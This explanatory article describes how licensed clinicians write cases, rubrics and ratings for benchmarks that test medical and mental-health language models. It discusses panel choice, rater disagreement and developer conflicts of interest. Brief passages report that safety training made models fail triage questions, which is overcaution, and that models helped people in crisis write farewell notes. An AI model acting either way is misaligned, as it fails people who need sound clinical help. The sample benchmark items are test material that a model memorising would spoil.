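# Licensed clinicians as labellers of evaluation data for medical and mental-health language models

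## What clinician-labelled evaluation data is

Clinician-labelled evaluation data is test material for language models in which licensed clinicians supply the judgements that determine a model's score. A licensed clinician is a person legally authorised to treat patients, such as a physician, psychiatrist, clinical psychologist, counsellor or clinical social worker. Developers and researchers recruit clinicians to find out how well a model handles clinical work, such as answering a patient's question or deciding how urgently someone needs care. Much of this work has no existing answer key, so a clinician has to write one.

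The data usually takes the form of a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method, so that different models can be tested on the same material. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, separates four elements: the phenomenon to be measured (say, safe advice about medicines), a task that stands in for it, a metric that turns performance on the task into a number, and a claim based on that number. Much of the argument over medical benchmarks is about whether the task is a good stand-in for the phenomenon, because if it is a poor one, the claim can be false even when the metric is sound.

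Each test item is a case, which may be a vignette (a short written description of a patient), a question from a patient, or a conversation that the model has to continue. The label is the recorded judgement that an evaluator scores the model against. It may be a correct option, a rating, or a decision on whether an answer met a requirement. The clinicians who label a dataset form its panel. Panels vary greatly in size. Six clinicians rated the transcripts for *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of high-risk mental-health conversations. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 physicians contributed to HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations.

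### Five jobs and one worried message

Clinicians can do five jobs in making an evaluation dataset, and few datasets need all five. An invented case shows how the jobs differ.

The first task is writing the case. Suppose a psychiatrist writes this message as a patient might type it to a chatbot: "I started sertraline on Monday for my anxiety. I've barely slept, I can't sit still and I feel worse than before. Should I just stop taking it?" Sertraline is an antidepressant that doctors also prescribe for anxiety. The psychiatrist deliberately leaves out the person's age, any other medicines, and whether the person has had thoughts of suicide, because patients often omit these details and a careful reply would have to ask for them.

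Next, if the case ends in a question with options, someone has to set the correct answer. Here the psychiatrist could ask how soon the person should speak to a clinician, offer four choices (emergency care now, the same day, the next routine appointment, no need), and mark "the same day" as correct. A computer can then score the model's answer simply by comparing it with the marked one.

A free-text reply has no option to compare, so the psychiatrist writes criteria instead. A criterion is one statement that an answer should or should not satisfy, and a rubric is the set of criteria, or of rating scales, that a grader uses to score an answer. In HealthBench, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes it, each criterion has a positive or negative point value and a mark for whether a given response met it. A small rubric of that kind for the sertraline message could look like this:

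| Criterion | Points | Met by an invented answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about thoughts of self-harm or suicide | +8 | No |
| Advises contacting the prescriber or a pharmacist promptly, before stopping | +6 | Yes |
| Explains that restlessness and poor sleep are common in the first days | +4 | Yes |
| Asks about other medicines or substances | +2 | No |
| Promises that the symptoms are harmless | −6 | Yes |

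The answer in the last column scores 6 + 4 − 6 = 4 points out of 20, or 20%. The weights depend on clinical judgement as much as the wording does. If a colleague gave the question about self-harm 3 points instead of 8, the maximum would fall to 15 and the same answer would score 27%.

The fourth job is rating models' answers. Clinicians mark an answer against each criterion in a rubric or judge it as a whole, for example on a five-point safety scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to serious mental-health situations to compare a new model with its predecessors. Marked options and rubrics can be reused to test later models, but a rating applies only to one answer from one model, so each new model's answers need new ratings.

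That is the reason for the fifth job, checking an automated grader. Many developers hand the rating to an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. Clinicians then grade a sample of the same answers, and the developer compares the two sets of marks. With the sertraline message, an LLM judge might mark the self-harm criterion as met because the answer ended with a crisis-line number, while a clinician would say that the answer contained no question about self-harm. How demanding the check is depends on the judge's task. In *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), an LLM judge compared free-text exam answers with a known correct answer, and an independent expert agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts sampled. That result does not carry over to the much looser task of deciding whether a reply "shows appropriate concern".

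### The move away from examination questions

For several years researchers could skip nearly all of this work, because licensing examination questions already had set answers. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected such questions into MedQA, which they introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* and which became the most widely used medical benchmark. Its English part holds 12,723 questions from real and mock versions of the United States licensing examination, each with one right option and three wrong ones. In a typical question, a 27-year-old man has pain on urination after unprotected sex on holiday, his urine culture is negative, and the model must choose among chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. The team recruited two doctors only to check, on a sample of 100 questions for each version of the examination, whether standard textbooks contained the evidence needed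 to answer. The best system of the time scored 36.7% on the English set, compared with 25% for guessing.

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the preceding five years relied on public benchmarks built from medical exams. Convenience explains much of this. The computer scientist Deborah Raji, interviewed for Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, called medical exams the lowest-hanging fruit, an easy dataset to compile and run.

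MedQA now has little left to measure among leading models. The best score rose from 60.2% in 2022 to 94.7% in the tests that Nananukul and Kejriwal ran in September 2026, against 87% for human experts and a pass mark of 60%. All fourteen of their models passed, including one with only 4 billion parameters, and the four strongest were too close to rank. (MedMCQA, a benchmark from Indian entrance examinations, still has some room: the best model reached 83.8% and experts 90%.)

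Those scores also depend on the question format. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve of the models the same questions without the answer options, and mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that drop probably comes from questions that make no sense without their options, such as those asking for the least likely diagnosis. The KMed Team at NAVER (2026), in *KMed-31B Technical Report*, had to screen out such items when it converted MedQA questions to free text for training. But a drop of 31 points is hard to attribute to these questions alone, and the format matters because patients do not come with answer options. Memorisation seems to be a smaller concern. The strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from the options alone, which suggests prior exposure, but most of their correct answers were to questions they could not reconstruct.

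Exam scores may be a misleading measure of a model's clinical ability even if the model has never seen the questions, because the exams were designed for people. A human candidate has also spent years around patients, so the exam can sample knowledge and leave other skills to training and supervision. A model with the same score may lack those skills. Alaa and colleagues treat this as a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure, and they tried to check it directly. They matched each MedQA question to ten hospital notes involving the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly but only 28% of the matched real cases. It got 29% of the cases right when it had answered the matching question correctly, so success on a question barely predicted success on the corresponding patients. The models tested are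 now old, GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and a shared drug code is a rough measure of similarity, so the experiment is better evidence that validity can be tested than of how today's models behave.

Broader comparisons support the same conclusion, but less strongly than their headlines suggest. Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, gathered 702 evaluations of 85 models from 168 studies and found a rank correlation of 0.59 between MedQA scores and performance on clinical tasks, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models in the same order. The correlation was weaker for communicating with patients, managing their care overall and extracting information from records. Two thirds of the "clinical" evaluations were also multiple-choice, which probably makes MedQA look more predictive of clinical performance than it is. Researchers at Mass General Brigham built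 a benchmark called BRIDGE from health records, case reports and consultations. According to Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026), the best of 95 models scored 44.8% on it, after scoring as high as 92 on medical exams. The two scores come from different tasks and scales, so the gap between them does not measure a loss of skill, but a hospital choosing a model could hardly have predicted the BRIDGE score from the exam score.

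An exam question must have one defensible answer, or candidates could appeal, and this limit matters most for mental health. "Which class of drug does sertraline belong to?" has one such answer, but "How soon should this person speak to a clinician?" may not, and nor may questions about what to record in the notes or how to comfort someone who is frightened. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) describes MENTAT, a dataset with psychiatric questions of both kinds. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged above 90% on diagnosis and treatment but under 50% on triage (judging urgency and the level of care) and on documentation. The lower scores partly reflect how the test was designed, because the psychiatrists wrote the triage and documentation questions to have several plausible options, and a model that chose a reasonable second-best option scored nothing.

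Training results also suggest that a model can improve at one of the two kinds of skill while getting worse at the other. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* cites a project, ConRub-Med, in which training a model against rubrics raised its score on the hardest part of HealthBench from 9.46 to 33.17 but lowered its score on a difficult multiple-choice test from 22.41 to 17.55.

Exam questions are still a cheap way to check medical knowledge, and in Kim and Yoon's data MedQA predicted clinical performance better than any other benchmark they examined. But exam questions cannot show how a model would reply to the sertraline message, and someone with clinical training has to say what a good reply is.

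### Three difficulties and the cost behind them

The resulting datasets are small. MENTAT has 203 base questions, of which 28 concern triage, so a single answer can move a model's triage score by more than three percentage points. Panels are also small. K-Bench used six raters, and one unusually strict clinician can shift the results of a panel that size.

Clinicians also judge the same material differently. In OpenAI's mental-health reviews, experts agreed on whether a response was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time, where random choices would agree half the time. Agreement can be lower still on finer scales. For MedHELM, a large collection of medical tasks, *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) gives an intraclass correlation of 0.43 between clinicians, which means that less than half the variation in their ratings came from real differences between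 the answers. A jury of language models agreed with the clinicians slightly better, at 0.47, but this is little reassurance about automated grading because the clinicians agreed so little with each other. If one psychiatrist marks "the same day" for the sertraline message and another marks "the next routine appointment", the dataset's makers have to decide whether one of them is wrong or both answers should count.

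The labels also reflect the people who made them. All nine of MENTAT's question writers and annotators were physicians practising in the United States, and Lamparth and colleagues warn against applying the dataset to other health systems. Even the invented rubric depends on the setting. "Contact the prescriber promptly" is good advice where a prescriber can be reached by phone, but much less useful to someone whose nearest psychiatrist is a day's travel away.

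More clinicians would ease all three difficulties, but their time is expensive. Exam questions already come with labels, so Nananukul and Kejriwal could run twelve models through 3,076 multiple-choice questions for about $61 in computing charges. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) observes that free-text answers are hard to evaluate on that scale because they depend on expert annotation. LLM judges remove only part of this burden, since safety-critical uses still call for expert oversight.

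Suppose a team wants three clinicians to rate four models' answers to 200 cases, at five minutes an answer. The rating alone would take 200 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 12,000 minutes, or 200 hours, not counting the time needed to write the cases and criteria. If the team decides it needs six raters instead, 200 hours will cover only 100 cases. Recruiting three of the six from a second country would show whether clinicians there give similar labels, but it would leave only three raters per country and no money for more cases.

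## Deciding which labels need a licensed clinician and choosing the panel

A team with 200 clinician hours can get more from them by giving clinicians only the labels that depend on clinical training. In the sertraline rubric, clinicians are needed mostly to write and weight the criteria. Any careful reader can tell whether a reply asks about other medicines, but deciding that this question is worth 2 points and the one about suicide is worth 8 takes some knowledge of antidepressants.

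### What clinical experience adds

Clinicians know how an illness looks and sounds when someone first describes it. The person in the invented message can't sleep or sit still. A layperson would probably attribute this to anxiety. A psychiatrist would also consider akathisia, a distressing restlessness that some psychiatric drugs cause, and early mania, which an antidepressant can trigger in a person with undiagnosed bipolar disorder. The right advice depends on which of the three it is, and that can't be determined from the message.

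Experience also helps a rater see which omissions are dangerous. Leaving out headaches as a side effect makes a reply about antidepressants incomplete, but never asking about suicidal thoughts may make it unsafe, because the drugs can increase such thoughts in people under about 25 during the first weeks of treatment. A lay rater could reasonably mark the two replies down equally, since each leaves out one thing.

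Clinicians also see what happens after the advice. Sending someone with this complaint to the emergency department carries a risk even though it seems cautious, because they may wait for hours, leave without seeing anybody and be slower to ask for help next time. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how likely the more serious explanations are.

Some labels depend on local practice and law. MENTAT, the psychiatric dataset from the previous section, includes questions on whether to admit a person against their will and how to bill for a visit. Lamparth and colleagues explain that an American psychiatrist decides how to bill by weighing the number of problems discussed, the risk, and the visit's length and complexity. Intelligent readers without that training could not work out the answer from the case, and neither could many psychiatrists from other countries.

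### What a licence does not guarantee

A licensed clinician may not know how people talk to chatbots. Most clinicians see patients by appointment, and can watch their faces and ask follow-up questions. A chatbot user may ask for a short story about a character who resembles them and wants to die. Transluce, a research organisation, ran into this problem in an evaluation published in August 2026, which tested 77 variants of AI systems with simulated users in mental-health crises. Its clinical working group helped to define 14 behaviours to look for. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven are less clear-cut, such as helping with creative writing that may be about the user's own suicide, and Transluce identified them only during the evaluation. To make the simulated users realistic, it relied partly on anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real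 conversations.

Licensed therapists do not always write good answers to strangers online. In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from a public counselling site, along with the most upvoted reply from a licensed therapist to each. Five mental-health professionals rated each of these replies, and each reply from the language model Llama 3.3, without knowing who or what had written it. The therapists' replies averaged 2.60 out of 5 for overall quality, against 4.29 for Llama's. The raters also flagged 17% of the therapists' replies and 14% of Llama's for medical advice that only a professional who had assessed the person should give. Posts on a public site are a poor guide to how these therapists work with their own clients, but a team that asks clinicians to write reference answers should have other clinicians check them.

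Rating is also a separate skill. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes a test of chatbots in simulated conversations about suicide risk. Fifteen licensed mental-health clinicians rated an early set of these conversations. When two clinicians rated the same conversation on the same dimension, they gave different ratings 57% of the time. The rubric may have caused some of this disagreement, but being licensed clearly wasn't enough to make the clinicians rate consistently.

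### Clinicians and lay raters on the same material

Giving clinicians and other people the same items to label can show whether their labels differ. The most detailed comparison here predates chatbots built on large language models. For *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (2018), Shing, Nair and colleagues collected posts from SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people who are struggling with suicidal thoughts or worried about someone else. Four volunteer specialists in suicide risk read the posts of 245 users and rated each user's risk as none, low, moderate or severe. Paid workers on the platform CrowdFlower did the same, after showing that they agreed with the researchers on seven clear examples. The table compares the two groups' consensus labels.

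| Experts' label | Crowd: none | Crowd: low | Crowd: moderate | Crowd: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (36 users) | 29 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Low (50) | 11 | 13 | 20 | 6 |
| Moderate (115) | 6 | 11 | 47 | 51 |
| Severe (44) | 1 | 1 | 8 | 34 |

The crowd and the experts chose the same level for 123 of the 245 users, or 50%. The crowd chose a higher level for 84 users and a lower one for 38. It matched 29 of the experts' 36 "none" labels and 34 of their 44 "severe" labels, but did badly on the levels in between.

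How much this matters depends on what the label is for. The crowd's labels were useful for picking out users who need a closer look, because the crowd rated 42 of the 44 severe-risk users as moderate or severe. The labels were much less useful for identifying severe risk itself. Sensitivity, the share of real cases that raters catch, was 34 of 44, or 77%. Specificity, the share of the remaining cases that raters correctly leave unflagged, was 139 of 201, or 69%. The crowd called 96 users severe, and the experts agreed about only 34 of them. A developer who tested a model against the crowd's labels would penalise it for not treating dozens of moderate-risk users as emergencies.

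Crowd workers also agreed with one another less than experts did. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.554 for crowd workers and averaged 0.812 between pairs of experts. However, the crowd figure appears to cover a larger set of 865 users.

Clinical training may not be the only reason for the gap. Shing and colleagues suggest that paid workers also cared less about the task than volunteers who had made suicide prevention their career. The experts were far more specialised than an ordinary panel. One coordinated suicide prevention for the US Veterans Administration, and another worked in emergency psychiatry at a children's hospital. The panel also included a doctoral student, so the comparison did not test the effect of licensing. Nobody knew what later happened to the users, so the table shows where the groups differed but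 not who was right. A team also cannot assume that lay raters will always err towards caution. Shing and colleagues mention an earlier study by Homan and colleagues in which two novices rating tweets tended to see no distress where the expert saw a little.

Instructions may explain part of the difference between raters, but the evidence here is weak. Two of the experts received a detailed guide to risk factors, and the other two received only the four definitions and a request to follow their training. Alpha was 0.837 for the pair with the guide, 0.768 for the pair without it, and between 0.804 and 0.831 for mixed pairs. Shing and colleagues take the higher agreement between the two experts with the guide as evidence that it helped, but with only two experts in each group, the difference could just as easily come from the experts themselves.

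Newer comparisons use replies from language models, which makes them closer to the labelling task considered here. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) has lay participants, clinically trained raters and LLM judges assess the same emotional-support replies. Raters decide whether each of nine behaviours is present and, if so, how severe it is. About three lay people rate each reply, and the study compares their majority vote with two experts' labels to calculate sensitivity and specificity. Lay participants also rate how helpful and desirable each reply is. These ratings are worth collecting separately, because a person can find a reply comforting without noticing that it encourages them to withdraw from friends.

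Lay raters are the better choice for some labels, such as whether a reply felt kind or was easy to follow, because these depend partly on the reader. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) asked general users and therapists to rate answers from therapists and from language models. Participants struggled to tell the two sources apart but still strongly preferred to seek help from a human therapist. The therapists were reluctant to recommend language models for anything beyond general information. Such a recommendation is a professional judgement about risk, which users' satisfaction can't replace.

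These comparisons, together with the reasons in the first part of this section, support a rough division of labour. Clinicians should set levels of risk and urgency, decide which omissions are dangerous and assign the weights. Trained lay raters can probably check whether something is plainly present or absent, and users should say how a reply came across to them. A team can test this division on its own material with a pilot in which two clinicians and the lay raters each label the same 50 answers. At five minutes per answer, the two clinicians would use a little over eight of the 200 hours. The pilot should deliberately include many bad answers, because if only five of the 50 contain the dangerous behaviour, one lucky guess changes the lay raters' sensitivity by 20 percentage points.

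### Choosing the panel

Published panels differ widely in membership. HLTH's *OpenAI Launches HealthBench to Evaluate Healthcare AI Safety* (2025) reports that HealthBench's physicians came from 60 countries and 26 specialties. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that more than 80 licensed mental-health experts helped develop that benchmark. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that these experts came from 22 countries, but this figure is less certain because the news brief was machine-written.

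| Panel | Members | Where they work | Stated credential | Who ran the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262, across 26 specialties | 60 countries | Physicians | OpenAI |
| MentalHealthBench | More than 80 | 22 countries, according to DoNews | Licensed mental-health experts | OpenAI |
| MENTAT | 9, all in psychiatric care | United States | Practising M.D.s | University researchers, including the panel itself |
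| CounselBench | 100, mostly counsellors, social workers and psychologists | United States | "Licensed or professionally trained" | University of Southern California |
| Transluce's working group | More than 30 | Organisations named are American | "Clinical experts" | Transluce, with data and access from developers |

The panel sizes are not directly comparable because the panels did different work. For instance, Transluce's experts helped define and validate the behaviours, and automated judges scored the conversations.

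**Profession and specialty** come first because they determine which questions the panel is competent to answer. CounselBench had one psychiatrist among its 100 raters. That is a reasonable mix for judging empathy but a weak one for judging advice about drugs, which most American counsellors and social workers cannot prescribe. In the same panel, 77 people listed depression or anxiety as a specialty and 33 listed crisis intervention, but only one listed psychosis and one bipolar disorder, so the panel would be a poor choice for labelling data from Transluce's simulated users with psychosis and mania. Physicians wrote and labelled everything in MENTAT, so the dataset leaves out the views of the social workers and nurses who also do much of the triage in practice. For the sertraline message, a sensible panel would include at least one psychiatrist or other prescriber.

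A broad medical panel can leave mental health thinly covered. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) identifies 610 mental-health conversations among the 5,000 in HealthBench. A developer using the whole benchmark would therefore draw about 12% of its cases from mental health, and a physician from any of 26 specialties might have written the criteria for them.

**Requiring years in practice** helps exclude raters who know the textbook but have seen few patients, but more experience does not necessarily mean better labels. Li and colleagues compared raters with different amounts of experience on 64 replies that every group had rated. Those with one to three years gave an average of 3.58 out of 5 for empathy, and those with more than ten years gave 2.97. The newest group flagged 19% of replies for medical advice, compared with 2% for people with five to ten years and 8% for the most experienced. Ratings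 of overall quality were similar (3.40 for the newest group and 3.30 for the most experienced). With six measures tested, the differences in empathy and medical advice could be due to chance, and the data don't show which group was right. Newer clinicians may apply the rules on advice more strictly because they learned them recently. A minimum of two or three years, with a range of experience above that, seems safer than a panel made up only of veterans.

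**Licence verification** protects against false claims, lapsed licences and loose descriptions of qualifications. The reliable method is to ask for a licence number and look it up in the regulator's register. Li and colleagues recruited 100 raters through the freelance platform Upwork and used licence numbers for 34 of them. For the rest, they relied on profiles on sites such as Psychology Today (38 people), LinkedIn histories (21), workplace or school directories (3) and Upwork profiles (4). These sources can show that a person has worked as a counsellor, but a LinkedIn page does not prove that they hold a current licence.

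A panel described as "licensed or professionally trained" may include people without a full, current licence. CounselBench's list of credentials has 11 entries for people still in training or under supervision, others for associates who are not yet fully licensed, and two for licences that the holder no longer has. It is therefore wrong to cite the dataset as the work of 100 licensed clinicians. An early version of the paper states that all the raters had formal clinical counselling training or certification, but the appendix of a later version, which adds GPT-5 to the models tested, lists only counselling-related training or relevant counselling experience as the condition. None of this makes the ratings worthless, and supervised trainees see plenty of patients.

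Choosing clinicians by **country and language** guards against labels that endorse advice that is correct only elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues deliberately limited MENTAT to one country, which makes its labels more coherent. HealthBench used 262 physicians across 60 countries, an average of between four and five per country, which is too few to represent a country's practice (a later section covers how well such labels carry over). Language needs a separate check because a psychiatrist who speaks Spanish as a second language may miss that an idiom about being tired of everything hints at suicide.

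**Therapeutic orientation**, the school of therapy in which someone trained, has no close equivalent in most of medicine. A cognitive behavioural therapist may want a reply to question an anxious thought and suggest an exercise. A person-centred therapist may think the same reply moves on from the feeling too quickly. If the whole panel comes from one school, that school's preferences become the definition of a good answer, and nobody on the panel is likely to notice. Recruiting from several schools guards against this. A panel with only two people from each school can reveal a disagreement between schools but can't measure it well.

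Independence from the developer is the last criterion in recruiting the panel and the hardest to meet, because the companies with the most interest in these tests also have the money to pay for them.

### When the developer pays the panel

OpenAI built HealthBench and MentalHealthBench, which test models it sells. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported OpenAI's claim about its own models on HealthBench. Health companies have built evaluations too. Spring Health, a mental-health company, developed VERA-MH with practising clinicians, suicide-prevention specialists and others. It also convened a safety and ethics council that includes executives from the insurer UnitedHealthcare and from Evernorth Health Services. Sword Health built the therapy benchmark MindEval with its team of licensed clinical psychologists.

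These companies have innocent reasons to be involved, since they have the users, the clinicians and an urgent need to know whether their products are safe. Without them, several of the largest datasets would not exist. But a conflict of interest can affect the labels even when everyone rates honestly, because the company chooses whom to hire and may prefer clinicians who are optimistic about AI. It also selects the cases and has the final word on the weights. In the sertraline rubric, changing one weight was enough to raise the answer's score, and a psychiatrist could defend either weight. If the same clinicians advise on how a model should behave and later help to test it, the model will do well partly because its makers trained it towards that panel's preferences, even if other clinicians would object.

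Pay also matters in a more ordinary way. A freelance rater who hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid seeming difficult, and an employee has a stronger one. Clinicians who are independent of AI companies can still have other interests. MENTAT's nine clinicians belong to the team that published it, so they have a stake in the dataset's reputation, though not in any particular model's score. Transluce's working group included an expert from Crisis Text Line, which supports people in crisis by text message. Such an expert may be more willing than other clinicians to reward replies that send people to a crisis line, possibly with good reason.

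Disclosure lets readers take such things into account. A useful statement would include who employed the clinicians, who paid them, whether they also advised on training, and who could overrule them on a criterion. Transluce went further than most by publishing a template of its legal agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and a detailed account of the conditions under which it worked, following the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard. The template shows what the developers were entitled to ask for.

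Disclosing that a company paid the panel does not show readers whether the scores are two points too high or ten. Changes to the procedure do more to limit bias. Raters should not know which model wrote an answer; in CounselBench, they did not know that any of the answers came from models. The company can fix the cases and weights before it sees any scores. The best safeguard is to release the material so that people the company does not pay can check it. OpenAI released HealthBench under an open licence, so the *HealthBench-Psych* team could have clinicians decide which conversations concerned mental health, run 20 models on them and score the answers with three LLM judges from different vendors. The leading models were statistically tied. *HealthBench-Psych* also reports that Anthropic and Meta now use HealthBench in their health testing, as OpenAI does, so any bias in it matters more.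 The team still used the criteria that OpenAI's physicians had written, so its analysis could detect a biased grader but not a biased rubric. To test the rubric, an outside panel would have to write its own criteria for a sample of the same conversations and see whether the models' ranking changed.

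## Writing realistic cases

Even a well-chosen panel will produce misleading labels if the cases look nothing like the messages a model receives. A team can ask its clinicians to invent cases, collect questions that patients have posted in public, adapt medical records, or have a language model play the patient. The sertraline message would look different in each. The psychiatrist wrote it in full sentences and began with the main symptoms. On a forum, a patient with the same symptoms might type "day 4 of sert and im crawling out of my skin, anyone else??" A hospital note would say something like "insomnia and psychomotor agitation after starting an SSRI" (the class of drug that includes sertraline). A language model playing the patient might begin by asking for help with sleep and mention the tablets only if the chatbot asked about medicines.

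The choice also affects privacy, the range of situations covered and the risk of contamination, in which test material leaks into training data. A model trained on a case and its answer can score well on that case without being able to handle a new one.

| Source | Realism | Privacy | Coverage | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' own writing | Sound clinical detail in a clinician's words | Little risk if writers invent or disguise the details | Whatever the panel thinks of | None before publication |
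| Public patient questions | Patients' own words | A web search may lead back to the author | What people post, usually without follow-up | High |
| De-identified records | Real combinations of symptoms in staff's words | Highest risk | Only people who reached care | Low while access is restricted |
| Simulated users | Replies that react to the model | Low, unless real chats shape them | Any situation, but the users tend to resemble one another | Low until someone publishes the profiles |

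### Cases written from scratch

Clinicians wrote every case in MENTAT, and Lamparth and colleagues used no language models for writing, checking or labelling. Five of the team's physicians proposed questions, each with five answer options and a marked best answer. Another clinician on the team then verified each question, and they settled conflicts by debate. This produced 203 base questions in five task types. The table gives average accuracy for the 21 models in the team's main results, and separately for those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Guessing would score 20%.

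| Task type | Questions | What the model has to decide | All models | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 50 | The most likely disorder | 77% | 91% |
| Treatment | 47 | Which drug or dose to use | 74% | 92% |
| Monitoring | 49 | What to check during treatment | 65% | 79% |
| Triage | 28 | How urgent the situation is and what to do next | 51% | 48% |
| Documentation | 29 | How to summarise or bill for a visit | 44% | 46% |

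The writers gave diagnosis, treatment and monitoring questions one correct answer each, and made only triage and documentation questions deliberately ambiguous. In one triage question, a psychiatrist notices a new patient across the gym. The patient smiles, waves and goes back to his workout, and the model must choose the most appropriate response. One psychiatrist might wave back, while another might worry about revealing the relationship to bystanders. The writer still marked a best answer, but eight experts also rated how valid each option was, and the team later converted their ratings into probabilities. The team kept questions on which the experts disagreed, because these two categories were meant to capture disagreement.

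The writers also removed demographic details that should not affect the decision. Almost all the questions use placeholders for the patient's age and ethnicity, and each question has male, female and non-binary versions. The team held back 20 questions for uses such as worked examples in prompts and tested models on the other 183. Running each once per gender gives 549 prompts, and running each with six ethnicities gives 1,098. The correct answer stays the same, so a consistent difference in accuracy between groups points to bias in the model. Accuracy on monitoring questions was 81% for male patients and 71% for female patients. It was 78% for patients described as "Black" and 70% for those described as "African American". Those two labels largely describe the same people, so the test may partly detect sensitivity to wording. Lamparth and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the biases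 when they examined them by hand.

The tested models included GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores no longer describe leading systems. The differences between task types have probably changed less. The larger commercial models were well ahead on diagnosis and treatment but had no advantage on the ambiguous tasks, where recent open models did better. Extra medical training didn't help much either. MMedS-Llama-3-8B, trained on a large collection of scraped and machine-generated clinical tasks, did no better on MENTAT than its general-purpose base model. Lamparth and colleagues attribute many triage failures to safety training, which can conflict with the right clinical action when a case involves violence or restraint.

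The clinicians made up even the intake reports in the documentation questions, so MENTAT exposes no patient's record. To limit contamination, the team left the answer options out of the sample questions in the paper and encrypted the files it put online. Encryption keeps web crawlers from collecting the answers by accident, but a developer could still decrypt the files and train on them.

The main weakness of these cases is that most are third-person summaries in which a psychiatrist has already picked out the relevant facts, which is a large part of the work in a real conversation. Writers can avoid this by composing the patient's messages instead. For *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers who turn to a chatbot. Each scenario has an opening message, a list of facts that the teenager might reveal later, and a description of what a safe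 response should include. A second clinician checked that the age, wording and level of risk sounded realistic. The writers also had to state whether a scenario came from one clinical case, several cases combined, a common pattern in their practice or their imagination. Any team could record this with little extra work, and would then know which cases need the most careful disguise and which rest only on a clinician's guess.

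### Public questions and hospital records

Public questions, such as those in CounselBench, preserve the misspellings, vagueness and odd emphasis that clinicians tend to remove. But a question that has been online for years is probably in the training data of most large models, perhaps along with its replies. Rewording it reduces the risk of contamination and makes the author harder to trace, but loses the authentic wording that was the reason for using it. Public questions also come only from people willing to describe their problem in public, usually in a single message, and nobody could ask them a follow-up question before the evaluation.

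Clinical records show which symptoms occur together in actual patients. In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) built Safe-Psych, a test of whether models can detect when they have too little information, using 1,048 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. Each note has up to five sections: presenting symptoms, psychiatric history, the psychiatrist's examination, the psychologist's tests and other relevant diagnoses.

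Two psychiatrists independently read every note and decided whether it contained enough information for a diagnosis. If it did, they named the diagnosis and marked the earliest section at which it was justified. Otherwise, they listed what was missing. A senior psychiatrist settled disagreements about sufficiency and diagnosis. A model receives the note one section at a time. If the psychiatrists marked the third section, the model should ask for more information after the first and second and make its diagnosis after the third. If they judged the whole note insufficient, the model should decline to diagnose at the end.

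The two psychiatrists agreed on whether the information was sufficient in 90.4% of cases. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because both called the note sufficient in 81% of cases. Two people who each labelled 86% of the notes sufficient at random would agree about 76% of the time. When both considered a note sufficient, they chose the same earliest section in 94.1% of cases.

These labels are lenient because the psychiatrists read the whole note before marking the earliest sufficient section. Someone who knows that a case ends in paranoid schizophrenia may find the first section more conclusive than a colleague who has read nothing else. This makes the results more worrying, since a diagnosis that came too early by this standard would almost certainly be too early by a stricter one. Most models diagnosed more than 60% of the insufficient cases even when told to abstain if the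 evidence fell short. With a neutral prompt, GPT-5.4 asked for more information after the first section in only about a quarter of the cases where it should have. The figures for insufficient cases are less reliable because only about 9% of the notes clearly belonged to that group.

The cases in Safe-Psych are a good deal less realistic than the original notes because they were edited to protect patients. Presacan and colleagues removed quotations from patients, mentions of relatives, exact dates, distinctive features such as tattoos, and medical conditions that seemed irrelevant to the diagnosis. They replaced ages and test scores with ranges and left out rare or violent cases that someone might recognise. They also discarded the hospital's original diagnoses, partly because the treating clinicians had met the patients and knew things that the edited notes no longer contained. A language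 model then translated everything into English. The resulting cases are a fair test of how well a model reads clinical notes, but they are a poor guide to how a distressed person writes.

The team narrowed the material further by filtering over 100,000 notes down to about 6,000, sorting those by length and taking the first 1,100, presumably the longest. A model most needs to detect missing information when a note is short, so a team with a similar aim should deliberately include some short notes. About 77% of the patients are women, and the team could not establish why. To limit leaks and misuse, people who want the data must give their affiliation and purpose and agree not to redistribute it.

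### What clinicians don't see

Invented cases and hospital records are both based on people who reached a clinic, so they share clinicians' limited view of how people use chatbots. Transluce found that many of the remaining problems in recent models arise when a model treats the person's situation as a practical task, for instance by helping to write farewell notes to relatives. Few psychiatrists have had a patient ask for that kind of help, so few would think to write a case about it.

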